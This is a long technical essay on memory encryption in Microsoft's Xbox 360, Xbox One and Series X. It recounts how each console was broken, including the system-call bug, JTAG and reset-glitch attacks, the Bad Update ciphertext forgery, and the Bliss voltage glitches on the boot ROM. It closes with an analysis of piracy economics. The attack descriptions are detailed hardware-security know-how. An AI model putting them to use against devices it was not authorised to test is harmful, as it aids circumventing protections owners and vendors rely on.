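Even if ciphertext that an attacker invents passes the check, it decrypts to random bytes, which are unlikely to do anything useful. Replaying old ciphertext is a more serious attack, because old ciphertext decrypts to meaningful data if the key, address and whitening value are unchanged. A replay also has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, provided that the check value behaves like a random number.

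How well the memory check resists deliberate tampering depends on how the engine computes the check value, and the sources disagree about that. Miceli calls it a CRC (cyclic redundancy check), a checksum that disks and networks use to catch accidental errors. Anyone can calculate which changes to the data leave an ordinary CRC the same, but Miceli says the console's version includes a secret key and covers both the plaintext and the ciphertext, which makes such changes much harder to find. *Reset Hack Glitch* instead describes "strong (Toeplitz ?) hashing", with the question mark in the original.

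Morais's patent supports the second description. In the patent, a Toeplitz function with a 1,039-bit key computes the check value. The key for a Toeplitz function is one bit shorter than the input and output combined. The input is a 128-byte line, or 1,024 bits, so the output must be 1,039 − 1,024 + 1 = 16 bits, the size that Miceli found in the console. If an attacker changes the input without knowing the key, only one key in 65,536 leaves the output the same.

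Morais and Andrews's patent also offers the option of SHA-1, a standard hash function, cut down to a shorter value. SHA-1 would need 240 successive steps for a single line, so it is an unlikely choice for hardware that has to check a line before the processor can use it. A keyed CRC and a Toeplitz function both work by XORing bits together and could look alike from outside. A Toeplitz function is therefore plausible, but only reading the circuits off the die could settle whether the console used one.

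### What stayed in plaintext

The Xbox 360 encrypted code and a small amount of sensitive data. Early hackers confirmed this by reading the console's memory through a debugging interface and then having the network adapter copy it directly. *Hypervisor (old notes)*, from Free60, a project to run other operating systems on the console, records that everything looked like plaintext through the debugging interface, which read memory through the processor. In the network adapter's copy, nearly all the code was encrypted but the data was not, though the notes call this copy imperfect. The hackers also found 256 KB of apparently random bytes at the bottom of memory and guessed that it was the hypervisor. Miceli gives the same size for the hypervisor.

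The network adapter saw ciphertext because its requests do not go through the security engine, which is inside the processor. The same applies to the graphics chip. In Hall's patent, a graphics processor outside the main chip shares the external memory with it, and the patent also claims a version in which the graphics processor contains the memory controller. The main processor encrypts a line before sending it over the bus between the two chips. The graphics processor has neither the keys nor the decryption hardware, so it could not read a texture that the main processor had encrypted.

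That is an inference from the layout, and Free60's notes cover the code and data of programs rather than textures. But it is hard to see how the console could have worked otherwise. The graphics chip's only other way to get data from the processor was to read the second-level cache, where everything is unencrypted. That cache was 1 MB and also served the three processor cores. Textures, 3D models and finished images needed far more space, so they had to be in main memory in a form that the graphics chip could read.

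To encrypt them, Microsoft would have needed a second engine in the graphics chip, with its own keys or a safe way to obtain the processor's. The patents give no sign that Microsoft wanted this. The threats they describe are that someone might replace the part of a program that performs security checks, or change a multiplayer game's code to gain an unfair advantage. Stealing a texture would not help with either. The Xbox 360 is therefore a precedent for protecting a small, carefully chosen part of memory, but not evidence of what encrypting graphics memory at full speed would require.

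However, leaving ordinary data in plaintext created a risk. Route 0 also held each program's stack, where the program keeps temporary values and the addresses of the code it should return to. The hypervisor marked stacks as non-executable, so an attacker could not run code placed there. But someone who could write to physical memory could change the return addresses and make signed code run in the wrong order. Anonymous Hacker reached the hypervisor this way in 2006.

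## How was the Xbox 360 broken, and did its memory encryption fail?

Hackers found four main ways to take over the Xbox 360, the first in 2006 and the last in 2025. Each let the attacker run their own code with the hypervisor's privileges, but only the 2025 attack targeted the memory encryption. The first two made the hypervisor read plaintext, and the third disrupted the processor during startup.

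### The system-call bug

A program asks the hypervisor for a service by making a system call. It puts a number in a processor register and hands over control, and the hypervisor looks up the number in a table listing where the code for each service is. The table was in the hypervisor's checked memory, so an attacker could not simply alter it.

According to Anonymous Hacker's advisory, the number was 64 bits long, but the hypervisor compared only the lower 32 bits with the highest number allowed. It then used all 64 bits to look up the table entry. A program could therefore put a valid number in the lower half and any value in the upper half.

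Each table entry is four bytes long, so the hypervisor multiplied the number by four, which moves every bit up two places. A bit set third from the top therefore ended up at the top of the address. Setting that top bit turns off the hypervisor's default, route 1, so the hypervisor fetched the table entry through the unprotected route 0. An attacker who had written a fake entry there in plaintext could choose what the hypervisor ran next.

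The fake entry overwrote part of the real table, and a read through route 1 would have failed the integrity check. But this read bypassed both the check and the encryption, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the cipher or its keys. Microsoft's design made this easier by letting the address determine whether an access was encrypted and checked. That saved a lookup, but it meant that one wrong bit in an address turned off both protections.

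In part 1 of his write-up, on icode4.coffee, Miceli traces the bug to a changed instruction. Earlier versions of the hypervisor made the same incomplete comparison, but it did no harm because they multiplied the number with an instruction that discarded the upper half. In version 4532, which Microsoft released on 31 October 2006, a different instruction kept all 64 bits. Miceli has no direct proof of the cause, but he suspects the compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions. Other instructions also changed between versions for no apparent reason, and he doubts that Microsoft's reviewers would have overlooked a deliberate change to such critical code.

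To plant the fake entry, the attacker had to write to physical memory. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* describes how the first version of the attack did this with the game *King Kong*, whose shaders, small programs for the graphics chip, had no digital signature. The hackers modified one so that the graphics chip wrote its results to addresses of their choice. These writes bypassed the security engine, so they could only put plaintext in memory, but that was enough for the attack. The hackers wrote the fake table entry and also altered the saved state of an idle thread. The second change made the kernel, the core of the operating system, issue the faulty system call with values they had chosen.

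The hackers had the attack working 16 days after Microsoft released the buggy version. They demonstrated it in public on 30 December 2006 and reached Microsoft on 3 January. Microsoft released a patch six days later.

### The JTAG attack: bringing the bug back

An updated Xbox 360 normally will not run older software. The startup code reads fuses on the processor die to count the updates installed, and compares that count with a value stored alongside each software version. In 2009, hackers bypassed this check using a leftover from the factory.

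During production, Microsoft needed software that would start on any console, so the startup code skipped the check that ties software to a particular machine if the data for that check was all zeros. At first this mode could only run the 2005 launch version of the system, which doesn't have the bug. A later bootloader (a program that loads the next one during startup) also applied updates in this mode if their data for the check was all zeros. Hackers could then make almost any console start version 4532, however many updates it had installed.

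They discovered this by decrypting the new bootloader, which required a console's CPU key, a permanent secret stored in the processor's fuses. They got the key from one console with the help of a timing attack, which uses the time a comparison takes to reveal a secret. The CPU key is separate from the memory encryption keys.

The hackers also wanted to stop depending on the *King Kong* disc. The console's flash controller can copy data straight into main memory, so they looked for a way to start such a copy and aim it. They found one component that could do each half of the job:

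- The system management controller (SMC), a small processor in the southbridge that looks after the fans and the power button, could start the copy but could not set its destination.
- The graphics chip's JTAG port, a connection that engineers use for testing, could set the destination, but the startup code disabled it before the kernel was running.

So the hackers set the copy's destination through the JTAG port early on, and a modified SMC program started the copy later, when the kernel requested the time from it. An owner had to reprogram the flash chip and bridge three points on the circuit board. After that, the console ran unsigned code within five seconds of starting. The copied data went into plaintext memory and triggered the same system-call bug, so this attack bypassed the memory protection the same way the first one did.

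In August 2009, before the hackers had released their work, Microsoft responded with an update that rewrote the earliest bootloader in the flash chip. Domke and Steil (2009), who led the Free60 project, warned owners not to install it. They estimated that one bootloader update in a thousand fails, which would have put tens of thousands of consoles at risk. This was a forecast, and they gave no count of consoles that actually failed. They also wanted owners to keep the older software. The startup code on later consoles also blocks the two buggy versions of the system.

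### The reset glitch

In 2011, a hacker known as GliGli published an attack that did not need the old bug. Like the original Xbox, the Xbox 360 starts through a chain of programs. Each program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next one and compares the hash with a stored value before running that program. GliGli's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, on Free60, explains that if the processor's clock is running slowly enough, a very short pulse on its reset line makes it get an instruction wrong instead of restarting. With a 100-nanosecond pulse at the right moment, the console accepted a bootloader that should have failed the comparison.

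Positive Labs' later *Xbox 360 security in details* reports that the pulse could affect simple arithmetic instructions, including the one that copies the value to be tested, but not the comparison or the jump that follows it. After a successful glitch, the copied value became zero, so the startup code treated the two hashes as matching.

GliGli's attack worked about one time in four. A modified SMC program kept restarting the console until an attempt succeeded, which usually took under 30 seconds on older models and sometimes a few minutes.

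On the redesigned "slim" consoles, the attack took place before the console had initialised its main memory, so the memory protection had nothing to protect yet. The program that made the comparison ran from memory on the processor die. On older models, the hackers glitched a slightly later comparison, when the security engine was already running and the next program was in encrypted memory. The encryption did not stop them, because the engine encrypts whatever the processor writes and so protected their bootloader in the same way as it would have protected Microsoft's.

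The attack on the slim consoles also depended on Microsoft's choice of cipher. The hackers needed to change an encrypted bootloader in the flash chip, and they didn't have the key. But Microsoft had encrypted it with RC4, as on the original Xbox. The hackers guessed that the new bootloader began with the same instructions as an older one they had already decrypted. From the guess and the ciphertext, they calculated part of RC4's random-looking stream and used it to encrypt a tiny program of their own, which read out the console's CPU key. With AES, the changed code would have decrypted to garbage. The hash comparison should have caught the change, but the hackers had glitched it.

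GliGli called the attack unpatchable on slim consoles, because the program that made the comparison did not check the fuses that mark old software as revoked. Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, agreed that it was generally impossible to patch. Microsoft made the attack harder on older models with an update that split their bootloader in two, as on the slims. According to Positive Labs, hackers then used a slower and less reliable version for almost six years. They later found better ways to slow the processor, and the latest version needs no add-on chip because the console's own SMC sends the pulse.

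### Bad Update: a buffer slightly too large

The hypervisor's software held up well until 2025, when Miceli published Bad Update, the first published way to take over an Xbox 360 running current system software without opening the case.

He first went through the system calls, which had grown from 65 at launch to 120, and found nothing he could use. The hypervisor can also run small programs that Microsoft has signed, mostly to help install updates. He collected about 25 of these from some 85 update packages (icode4.coffee, part 2). One of them, a bootloader updater, was unusual in that it stored working data in route 3 memory, which is encrypted but has no check values, and then read the data back and acted on it.

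The program put its data there because of its size. It has to decompress the update, and the decompressor needs a buffer with room for two blocks of 32 KB and a small control structure. That is slightly more than one slot of check values can cover:

```
One slot covers:    512 lines x 128 bytes               =  65,536 bytes
Buffer needed:      2 x 32,768 bytes + control structure >  65,536 bytes
```

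The two blocks fill a slot exactly, which leaves no room for the control structure. Microsoft could have spread the buffer over two slots, but the program would have had to handle a jump in addresses at the boundary. The slot number is part of the address, so this jump occurs even when the memory is continuous. Microsoft instead used encrypted memory without check values. Miceli notes that a slightly smaller block size would have let the buffer fit.

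The control structure contained several pointers, which are stored memory addresses. One of them specified where the hypervisor would write the decompressed data. Anyone who could change that pointer could make the hypervisor overwrite itself.

### Ciphertext made to order

Miceli could change the buffer's ciphertext, but he needed it to decrypt to a pointer to one particular place.

The console itself could supply the right ciphertext. Microsoft had included system calls that let a game keep its own data in encrypted memory, perhaps to hide keys from someone reading the memory chips. Miceli doesn't know whether any game used these calls. A program could use them to write data through route 3, then read the ciphertext back from the same location through route 0. The security engine had encrypted the data with the real key, for the right address, so Miceli could get any data encrypted without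 learning the key.

The ciphertext would later decrypt correctly only under the same key, address and whitening value. Miceli could choose the address and keep the key by leaving the console running, so he only had to match the whitening value, which had 1,024 possibilities. When the hypervisor picks this value at random, a recorded ciphertext has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being valid each time the update program runs, and about 710 runs give an even chance of at least one match.

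Miceli couldn't see the whitening value, but he could recognise a match, because under the same value equal data gives equal ciphertext. The update program begins by filling the buffer with zeros. He recorded the ciphertext of some zeros along with that of his false pointer, then ran the program repeatedly and watched the memory through route 0. With invented values, it might look like this:

```
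Recorded earlier   zeros 5C1E   false pointer A907
Run 1              zeros 20B4   different whitening value
Run 2              zeros E13D   different whitening value
...
Run 688            zeros 5C1E   same value, so A907 will decrypt to the false pointer
```

Researchers exploited the same repetition on AMD's and Intel's server processors to work out secrets, whereas Miceli used it to tell when his forgery would be valid.

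Miceli first tried the method on some of the operating system's code, which is also on route 3. The kernel may not write to code pages, but that rule applies only to the processor's ordinary accesses. The graphics chip and the southbridge can write anywhere in main memory, and Miceli found that he could also get the hypervisor to copy data there. Within a minute he had replaced Microsoft's code with his own code, which turned the console's ring of lights orange.

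### Winning the race

Attacking the update program was harder because it was running at the time. Miceli had to replace the pointer's ciphertext after the program set the pointer and before it finished using it. The change also had no effect while the processor's cache held a decrypted copy of the line, because the processor used that copy instead of main memory. His first target was a pointer that the program used fewer than 300 instructions after setting it, too soon for the copy to leave the cache. The output pointer was a better target because the program returned to it for every block it decompressed.

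To improve his chances, Miceli used another feature meant for games. A game can reserve part of the second-level cache for passing data to the graphics chip. He reserved half of it, so that the update program's data had less room and the processor fetched it from main memory more often. His write-up gives these times:

| Stage of the work | Time to success |
|---|---|
| Replacing operating system code in encrypted memory | 30 seconds to 1 minute |
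| Overwriting the hypervisor, with the whitening value fixed for the test | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Same attack with random whitening values | None in 30 minutes |
| After changing which hardware threads ran the attack | One overwrite every 10 to 15 minutes |
| After reserving half the cache | One overwrite every 2 to 3 minutes |

The false pointer led to the last 64 KB of the hypervisor. This memory is on route 1, but its protection did not help because the hypervisor wrote the data itself. The engine encrypted the new contents and stored matching check values. An integrity check can detect changes made to memory from outside the processor, but this change came from inside it.

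The hypervisor wrote Microsoft's own bootloader code in blocks of up to 32 KB, and Miceli could not choose their contents. But the last block contained a pair of instructions that would let him change any single byte of the hypervisor's memory if they landed in the right place. He detected when that block had arrived by looking at the hypervisor's memory through route 0. He could see only ciphertext, but the last block was shorter than the rest, so it changed a shorter stretch of it. Once he could change single bytes, he took full control and turned off the signature checks.

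The released version of the attack starts from a hacked saved game, which exploits a bug in *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland* or *Rock Band Blitz* to run the attacker's initial code. *ABadAvatar*, by shutterbug2000, reproduces the attack's original documentation, which gives a success rate of 30% and a running time of up to 20 minutes. Miceli had put the rate at about 35% in his own tests. The owner has to repeat the attack every time they switch on the console.

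The attack has since become much more reliable. Notebookcheck's *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2* reported in August 2025 that a new version succeeded about 80% of the time. For one tester, the final stage took between 9 seconds and nine and a half minutes. The article credits the improvement to calculating whitening values in advance but gives no further detail. Miceli had already outlined a way to avoid waiting for a match by collecting the ciphertext for all 1,024 values beforehand. For one 16-byte block at one address, that dictionary takes 16 KB.

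Free60's *Bad Update Hack* says that the attack works on every Xbox 360 model, and that the software version it targets, from November 2019, was still the latest in October 2025. Miceli reported the flaw to Microsoft before publishing it.

### What the missing check would have done

Miceli thinks Microsoft knew other software could alter route 3 memory, because the hypervisor almost never reads that memory back and acts on it. The hardware did not enforce this rule, so programmers had to follow it themselves. The update program broke the rule, and that one exception was enough for an attack because any game can usually get one of these signed update programs to run, on any version of the system software.

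A check value would probably have stopped the attack when Miceli replaced the pointer. His ciphertext was genuine, so it decrypted correctly and the cipher alone could not reject it. But on route 1, the check value on the die would have matched the data the hypervisor had written, so Miceli's replacement would almost certainly have failed the check.

A longer whitening value would only have slowed him down. His first test took between 30 seconds and a minute to find a match. With 20 bits instead of 10, the same search would have taken 1,024 times as long, or roughly 8 to 17 hours, which is possible on a console that stays switched on. Microsoft also had no room for a longer value, because the hypervisor's page-table entries are 32 bits long and the other fields take up 22 of them.

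None of the published attacks recovered a memory key or decrypted traffic recorded from the memory bus. Bad Update, the only one that attacked the encryption, depended on memory that was encrypted but had no integrity protection. It also required software already running on the console to obtain the ciphertext. Someone with only a tap on the bus could record old ciphertext and replay it, but could not make the console encrypt a chosen pointer.

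This is good evidence that the encryption was not the console's weakest point, but it doesn't prove that the cipher was sound. After 2011, hackers who wanted to see what was in memory could glitch the console and let the processor decrypt it, so they had little reason to attack the keys. The way the console made those keys may have been a weakness. GliGli found that on older models, someone with access to the circuit board could switch off the hardware random-number generator. The startup code checks for this only by counting how many bits of the number are 1, and a fixed number could pass that test. But the keys also depend on the console's fuses and on a counter that tracks time, so disabling the generator alone would not have revealed them.

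## How do the Xbox One and Series X protect memory, and how was the Xbox One broken?

Microsoft and AMD built the Xbox One, released in 2013, around an SoC (system on a chip), a single die that holds both the processor cores and the graphics processor. On the first Xbox 360 models, the graphics chip was separate from the processor that contained the encryption engine, so Microsoft had to leave textures in plaintext. On a shared die, one engine could encrypt and decrypt data for both the processor cores and the graphics processor. There is little public evidence that Microsoft did this in the Xbox One, and somewhat better evidence that it did in the Xbox Series X, the 2020 successor.

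### The edge of the die

Tony Chen, who started working on Xbox security in 2011 according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*, drew the console's trust boundary around the die. 3mdeb's notes on his 2019 talk give cost as a reason. Modifying the 28-nanometre features of AMD's chip would cost an owner far more than about ten games, the benchmark Chen's team used. Outside the die, an owner only has to connect a device that imitates the flash chip, hard drive or memory.

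A small security processor, probably built into the console's main chip (the SoC), controls how the console starts. A conference abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) places the security processor's boot ROM inside the SoC, and *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a community wiki page by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, also puts the processor on the die. 3mdeb calls it a separate chip, probably by mistake. A separate chip would have left a bus to tap between it and the main processor, much like the one Huang tapped on the original Xbox.

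According to 3mdeb, only the boot ROM can use the console's global key, which protects the first bootloader. Each later stage can use its own keys only while it needs them. The security processor records a hash of every stage in special registers. It also enforces the fuses that revoke old software, which should prevent downgrades like the one that enabled the Xbox 360's JTAG attack. The operating system's main partition is read-only, and updates replace it entirely, so a full restart returns the console to a trusted state.

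Emily and colleagues think only code on the security processor can use the keys stored there. To open an encrypted disk image, the operating system seems to send the image's header to the security processor, get back the key for that image, and do the rest of the decryption itself. The wiki labels parts of this as guesswork.

### Which memory does the Xbox One encrypt?

According to the only sentence on memory encryption in 3mdeb's notes, the processor decrypts a game and then stores it in DRAM, encrypted with a different key. Someone who copies the memory therefore can't read the game or match the copy against the encrypted file on the disc.

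That sentence might refer only to the game's code, as on the Xbox 360, or also to the textures, 3D models and sound that make up most of a game's size. The notes don't mention images that the graphics processor creates while the game runs. They also don't specify the cipher or whether the console makes a new key each time it starts.

In his abstract, Chen promises to explain how Microsoft dealt with the fact that data read from DRAM "cannot be trusted". To do that, the processor would have to detect changes to the data, which encryption alone does not allow. The security processor's hashes cover software as the console loads it, but a game's data changes constantly while it runs. Microsoft may have kept something like the Xbox 360's on-die check values, but neither Chen's abstract nor 3mdeb's notes describe any.

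### From 68 to 560 gigabytes per second

An encryption engine only has to process data that leaves the die, and this amount grew quickly from one console to the next:

| Console | External memory | Peak external bandwidth | Large memory on the die, besides caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One (2013) | DDR3 | 68 GB/s | 32 MB of SRAM, about 200 GB/s |
| Xbox One X (2017) | 12 GB of GDDR5 | 326 GB/s | None |
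| Xbox Series X (2020) | 16 GB of GDDR6 | 560 GB/s | None |

Microsoft gave the first Xbox One fairly slow external memory and compensated with fast SRAM on the die. GfxSpeak's *Microsoft talks Xbox One and Kinect at Hot Chips* puts the SRAM's peak bandwidth at 204 GB/s. AnandTech's *The Xbox One* lists only 102 GB/s and says Microsoft reached a total of about 200 GB/s by adding the bandwidth of the external memory and of a 30 GB/s link between the processor and the graphics hardware, a method AnandTech rejected. Microsoft's later slides list 200 GB/s for the SRAM alone, which supports GfxSpeak's figure.

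Data in the SRAM never crossed the circuit board, so under Chen's rules it didn't need encryption. Microsoft dropped the SRAM from the Xbox One X because the external memory had become fast enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Details Xbox One X Scorpio Engine SoC*. In testing, Microsoft reached 285 GB/s from this memory, out of a theoretical peak of 326 GB/s. Memory seldom reaches its peak, so the gap is not evidence that encryption slowed the console.

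Total bandwidth, including the SRAM, roughly doubled between 2013 and 2020, but bandwidth between the die and the rest of the board grew about eightfold. The work for any engine that encrypted all of that traffic would have grown by the same factor. The 560 GB/s figure applies to only 10 GB of the Series X's memory, and the other 6 GB runs at 336 GB/s (Paternoster, Maki and colleagues, 2021, *XBOX SERIES X SoC*).

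### One line on a slide

The best public evidence that a console encrypts fast graphics memory is *Xbox Series X System Architecture* (Andrews and Grossman, 2020). Andrews and Grossman, of Microsoft's silicon team, gave this presentation on the console's chip in August 2020 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design. Its memory specifications include the line "DRAM security: full BW crypto, integrity check regions", where BW stands for bandwidth.

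The natural reading of the first half is that the encryption keeps up with the memory at 560 GB/s. Andrews and Grossman do not name the cipher, but AES, with its 16-byte blocks, gives an idea of what this would take:

```
560 GB/s / 16 bytes per block    =  35 billion blocks per second
35 billion / 20 memory channels  =  1.75 billion blocks per second per channel
```

The console's graphics processor runs at 1.825 GHz. At that speed, an AES circuit that started a new block every clock cycle could serve one channel, even if each block took many cycles to finish. Twenty such circuits could handle the whole memory, so Microsoft's claim is plausible, though Microsoft may have built the engine differently.

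The claim probably includes graphics data. In Andrews and Grossman's diagram, the processor cores, graphics processor, display hardware and video decoders all reach memory through the same on-die network and the same 20 channels. Graphics needs most of the bandwidth, so an engine that excluded graphics data would have little need to run at 560 GB/s. However, the line gives the engine's speed without specifying how much of the memory it covers, so the Series X could still let software leave some areas in plaintext, as the Xbox 360 did with route 0.

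An encryption engine can also run at full bandwidth and still add delay. If it works like an assembly line, it can take in data as fast as the memory delivers it, but each piece arrives slightly later than it would without encryption. Andrews and Grossman give no figure for this delay, or for the engine's power consumption and area on the die. They do describe the area needed for several other features, calling it "minor" for ray tracing, which simulates how light travels. Paternoster and colleagues devote much of their talk to the chip's power use, but they don't give a figure for memory encryption either.

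Paternoster and colleagues list support for AES on a slide about the security processor and the Media Streaming Platform, the hardware that handles data from the solid-state drive. AES would be a sensible choice for memory too, but the slide doesn't establish that the memory uses it. Andrews and Grossman give a speed of more than 5 GB/s for the platform's four encryption engines and four hashing engines. That figure doesn't describe memory encryption, and 5 GB/s is less than a hundredth of the memory's bandwidth.

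The slides also don't show whether the encryption changes with every write, which would prevent the repeated ciphertext that Miceli exploited on the Xbox 360.

### Why only regions?

In the second half of the line, Andrews and Grossman limit the integrity check to "regions", but they don't say how large the regions are or what they contain. The Xbox 360 checked its hypervisor, page tables and key storage, which would be obvious candidates on the Series X too.

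Checking everything would have been expensive. The Xbox 360's method, with two bytes on the die for every 128-byte line, would need far more space on the Series X than all its main caches combined:

```
Lines in 16 GB:          16 GB / 128 bytes      =  134,217,728
Check values on die:     134,217,728 x 2 bytes  =  256 MB
Main caches on the die:  4 MB + 8 MB + 5 MB     =   17 MB
```

Microsoft could have stored the check values in DRAM instead, with a tree of counters like the one in Gueron's engine. That engine uses 26 MB of tags and counters for 96 MB of data. At that ratio, the tags and counters would fill about 3.4 GB of the console's 16 GB, and reading and writing them would use some of the memory bandwidth. Trees with less overhead are possible, but Microsoft had reason to avoid using extra memory. Andrews and Grossman show that the price of DRAM had fallen by only about 5% a year over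 the previous eight and a half years, compared with a traditional 30%. Their team had been planning ways to reduce the DRAM in a console since 2007.

The size of the checked regions matters for security. Miceli got into the Xbox 360 through a buffer that was slightly too large for one slot of check values, and the slides don't rule out a similar gap on the Series X. They also don't mention freshness, so it isn't clear whether the console would detect a replay.

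If the Series X's encryption engine sits between the graphics processor and memory and encrypts the processor's writes, a malicious graphics program could plant data that decrypts correctly. In the *King Kong* attack, the Xbox 360's graphics chip could only plant plaintext, because its writes bypassed the engine. To prevent such attacks on the Series X, Microsoft would have to restrict which addresses the graphics processor can access.

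### Sony and Nintendo

The slide describes only Microsoft's console. It remains an open question whether the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5, Switch or Switch 2 encrypts its main memory. The REcon slides cover only the memory of the PlayStation 4's southbridge, not the memory that games use.

A commenter in crtasm's thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, an online discussion of a 2026 attack, says that two of the Switch 2's small system processors use lockstep. In lockstep, a pair of cores execute the same instructions and the hardware compares their results, so a glitch that affects only one core would show up as a mismatch. This makes glitching harder but does not hide data in memory.

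### Collateral Damage

In 2024, hackers published Collateral Damage, a software exploit for the Xbox One. The console runs more than one operating system at once, and the exploit took control of the kernel in the one that runs ordinary apps but did not compromise the more privileged HostOS. For that reason, landr0id, who helped write the exploit, says in crtasm's thread that he and his co-author wouldn't really call it a proper hack of the console.

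Even so, other researchers later obtained decrypted games, and landr0id says neither he nor his co-author had expected games to be readable from that part of the system. Encrypting memory does not prevent this kind of theft, because the engine decrypts data for any program that has permission to read it. The hypervisor and the page tables are responsible for keeping programs apart.

### Bliss: two glitches in the boot ROM

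Markus Gaasedelen presented a much more powerful attack, Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. He attacked the boot ROM because Microsoft could replace almost everything else. His abstract, reproduced by Thinkst, explains that Microsoft signs each layer of the system separately and ties it to a changing set of keys, so breaking one version of the hypervisor doesn't let a hacker decrypt the next. The boot ROM is the only critical code outside this arrangement, because it is fixed in the chip.

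The boot ROM's executable code takes up only about 19 KB, according to Semiconductor Engineering. According to a viewer's summary in crtasm's thread, someone had to read the code from the chip with a scanning electron microscope. The viewer also reports that the code contained no bugs, so having it was not enough to break the console.

Microsoft had also prepared for glitching, which had defeated the Xbox 360. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, so an attacker can't easily tell which instruction is running. It doesn't output the usual progress codes. It does much of its work in a restricted mode, in which a memory protection unit (MPU) limits the memory it can read, change or execute. Hardware also checks instructions for errors as the processor fetches them.

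Pulses on the reset line had worked on the Xbox 360 but were not an option on the Xbox One, according to a press report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026). Gaasedelen instead briefly pulled down the chip's supply voltage. The press report and TechSpot describe this as the processor's own supply, but Semiconductor Engineering and a hacker who later repeated part of the work identify it as the North Bridge supply. Gaasedelen timed the voltage drops by measuring power consumption and watching signals on the chip's pins.

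Semiconductor Engineering describes the attack as follows:

1. Early in the boot process, a glitch makes the security processor skip the loop that sets up the MPU. Memory intended only for data now also allows code to run.
2. The boot ROM starts copying the header of the next bootloader from flash. The attacker has already replaced this header.
3. A second glitch during the copy corrupts the values that the processor restores to its registers, and it jumps to an address that the attacker has chosen.
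4. The processor runs code hidden in the header. The glitch also corrupts saved registers that belong to the privileged mode, which lets this code escape the restricted mode and take full control.

Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000. If each attempt took one second, success would take nearly three hours on average. These odds assume that the attacker has already found good settings for the timing and the pulse, which takes millions of test runs.

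The talk also included a preliminary glitch that makes the console output its progress codes again. Torus independently reproduced the glitch in *Achieving Bliss Part 1*. Microsoft had disabled the codes with fuses, but some of the chip's pins change voltage shortly before the security processor checks that setting. Torus used this change to trigger a circuit that pulled the 1.2-volt supply down to roughly 0.4 volts about 150 nanoseconds later, and the codes reappeared.

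Torus built the circuit from a hobbyist microcontroller board, a driver chip and two transistors soldered on top of each other, after removing capacitors that would have steadied the power supply. Leaked circuit diagrams helped Torus find the right points on the console's board. This work confirms that someone with modest parts and a lot of patience can glitch the security processor. Torus had not yet attempted the two glitches that take control, so the work does not reproduce the full attack.

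### Why the memory encryption did not matter

Bliss takes effect before the security processor derives its keys or checks any signatures. Semiconductor Engineering says the attacker can then decrypt every stage of the firmware and bypass the later signature checks. According to the report Schneier quotes, the attacker can run unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt games. TechSpot adds that an owner could load a different operating system.

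The attacker does not need to break the encryption of external memory. The boot ROM runs inside the die, and according to the viewer's summary, its first instructions run before external memory works. The second glitch occurs while the processor is copying the header, before it has verified anything. Microsoft could not remove this copying step because a processor has to read untrusted data before it can check it.

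Once the attacker's code runs on the security processor, it is on the trusted side of the encryption. The code controls what the rest of the chip runs, and the encryption engine decrypts memory for those programs as it does for Microsoft's. The code can also use the security processor's keys to decrypt games and system software without reading memory. Integrity checks would not help either, since they accept whatever the processor itself writes.

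Chen had assumed that attackers would have access to every pin, which includes the power pins, so Bliss was the kind of attack Microsoft had set out to resist. Encryption protects the data pins, but a chip needs other defences against someone who controls its power supply.

### Which consoles are affected?

Microsoft cannot patch the boot ROM in consoles it has already sold, because the code is part of the silicon. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) notes that a software update wouldn't stop the attack. Microsoft might still be able to keep hacked consoles off its online service. The viewer who summarised the talk points out that Microsoft's servers can identify a 2013 model, even if they can't detect the hack.

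According to commenters in crtasm's thread, Bliss works only on that original model, with the first version of the chip. One says Microsoft had included some protection against glitching in that version but hadn't finished debugging it, so it enabled it only in later production runs. Another says the console did monitor its power supply and Gaasedelen found a way around this. Both could be right if the first chips had some defences switched on and others off.

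According to the first of these commenters, later consoles such as the Xbox One X also split the security and reset functions between two processor cores. These consoles are probably harder to glitch, but attackers have a better starting point now that they can study the original model in detail. Another commenter says that Gaasedelen did not investigate the current generation, which includes the Series X, so Bliss is not evidence either way about how well that console's boot ROM would resist attack.

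## Was memory encryption worth its cost in a console?

A company that sells a console below cost earns the money back only if the owner buys games. In the slides for his 2002 talk, Huang estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on every original Xbox and had to sell about 20 games to make up for it. He thought Microsoft earned around $7 on another publisher's game and three to four times as much on one of its own, and he assumed that owners bought one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers. These inputs give a somewhat lower number than 20:

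```
Average profit per game:     (1 x $21 to $28  +  2 x $7) / 3  =  about $12 to $14
Games to recover the loss:   $100 / $14  to  $200 / $12       =  about 7 to 17
```

Huang was an outsider and his figures apply only to that console in that year, but they give a sense of scale. An owner who bought 20 games spent about $1,000 and brought Microsoft roughly $230 to $280 in profit, while one who copied 20 games left Microsoft with the loss on the hardware.

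According to 3mdeb's notes on Chen's 2019 talk, piracy can threaten a console maker's existence, and Sega is the best example. The notes give no sales figures. Sega's Dreamcast used its own disc format, but Huang explains that the drive could also read ordinary CDs and that a back door in the operating system let people run programs from them. Memory encryption would not have stopped copied games from running, because the console itself loaded them.

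### The attacker's sum

According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted it to cost more to modify an Xbox One than to buy ten games, or about $600. The notes don't specify what that cost includes. It makes most sense as a cost per console, because attackers can spread the cost of their research over everyone who uses the result.

Suppose an attacker spends F once on research and c on modifying each console, and gains g from each of N consoles. The attack pays when

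```
N x g  >  F + N x c
```

The attacker breaks even at F / (g − c) consoles if g is larger than c, but loses more with every additional console if c is larger than g. The table below uses $600 for g, the price of ten games the owner no longer has to buy, and a research cost of $100,000.

| | $50 modification chip | $650 modification |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per console, minus its cost | $550 | −$50 |
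| Consoles needed to break even | 182 | No number is enough |
| Result after 1,000 consoles | $450,000 profit | $150,000 loss |

Making the research more expensive helps much less. Even if F were $10 million, the attacker with the $50 chip would break even at about 18,000 consoles. Nintendo had sold about 73 million Wiis by the end of 2010, according to Bushing and colleagues. A company that makes millions of identical machines therefore has to raise c.

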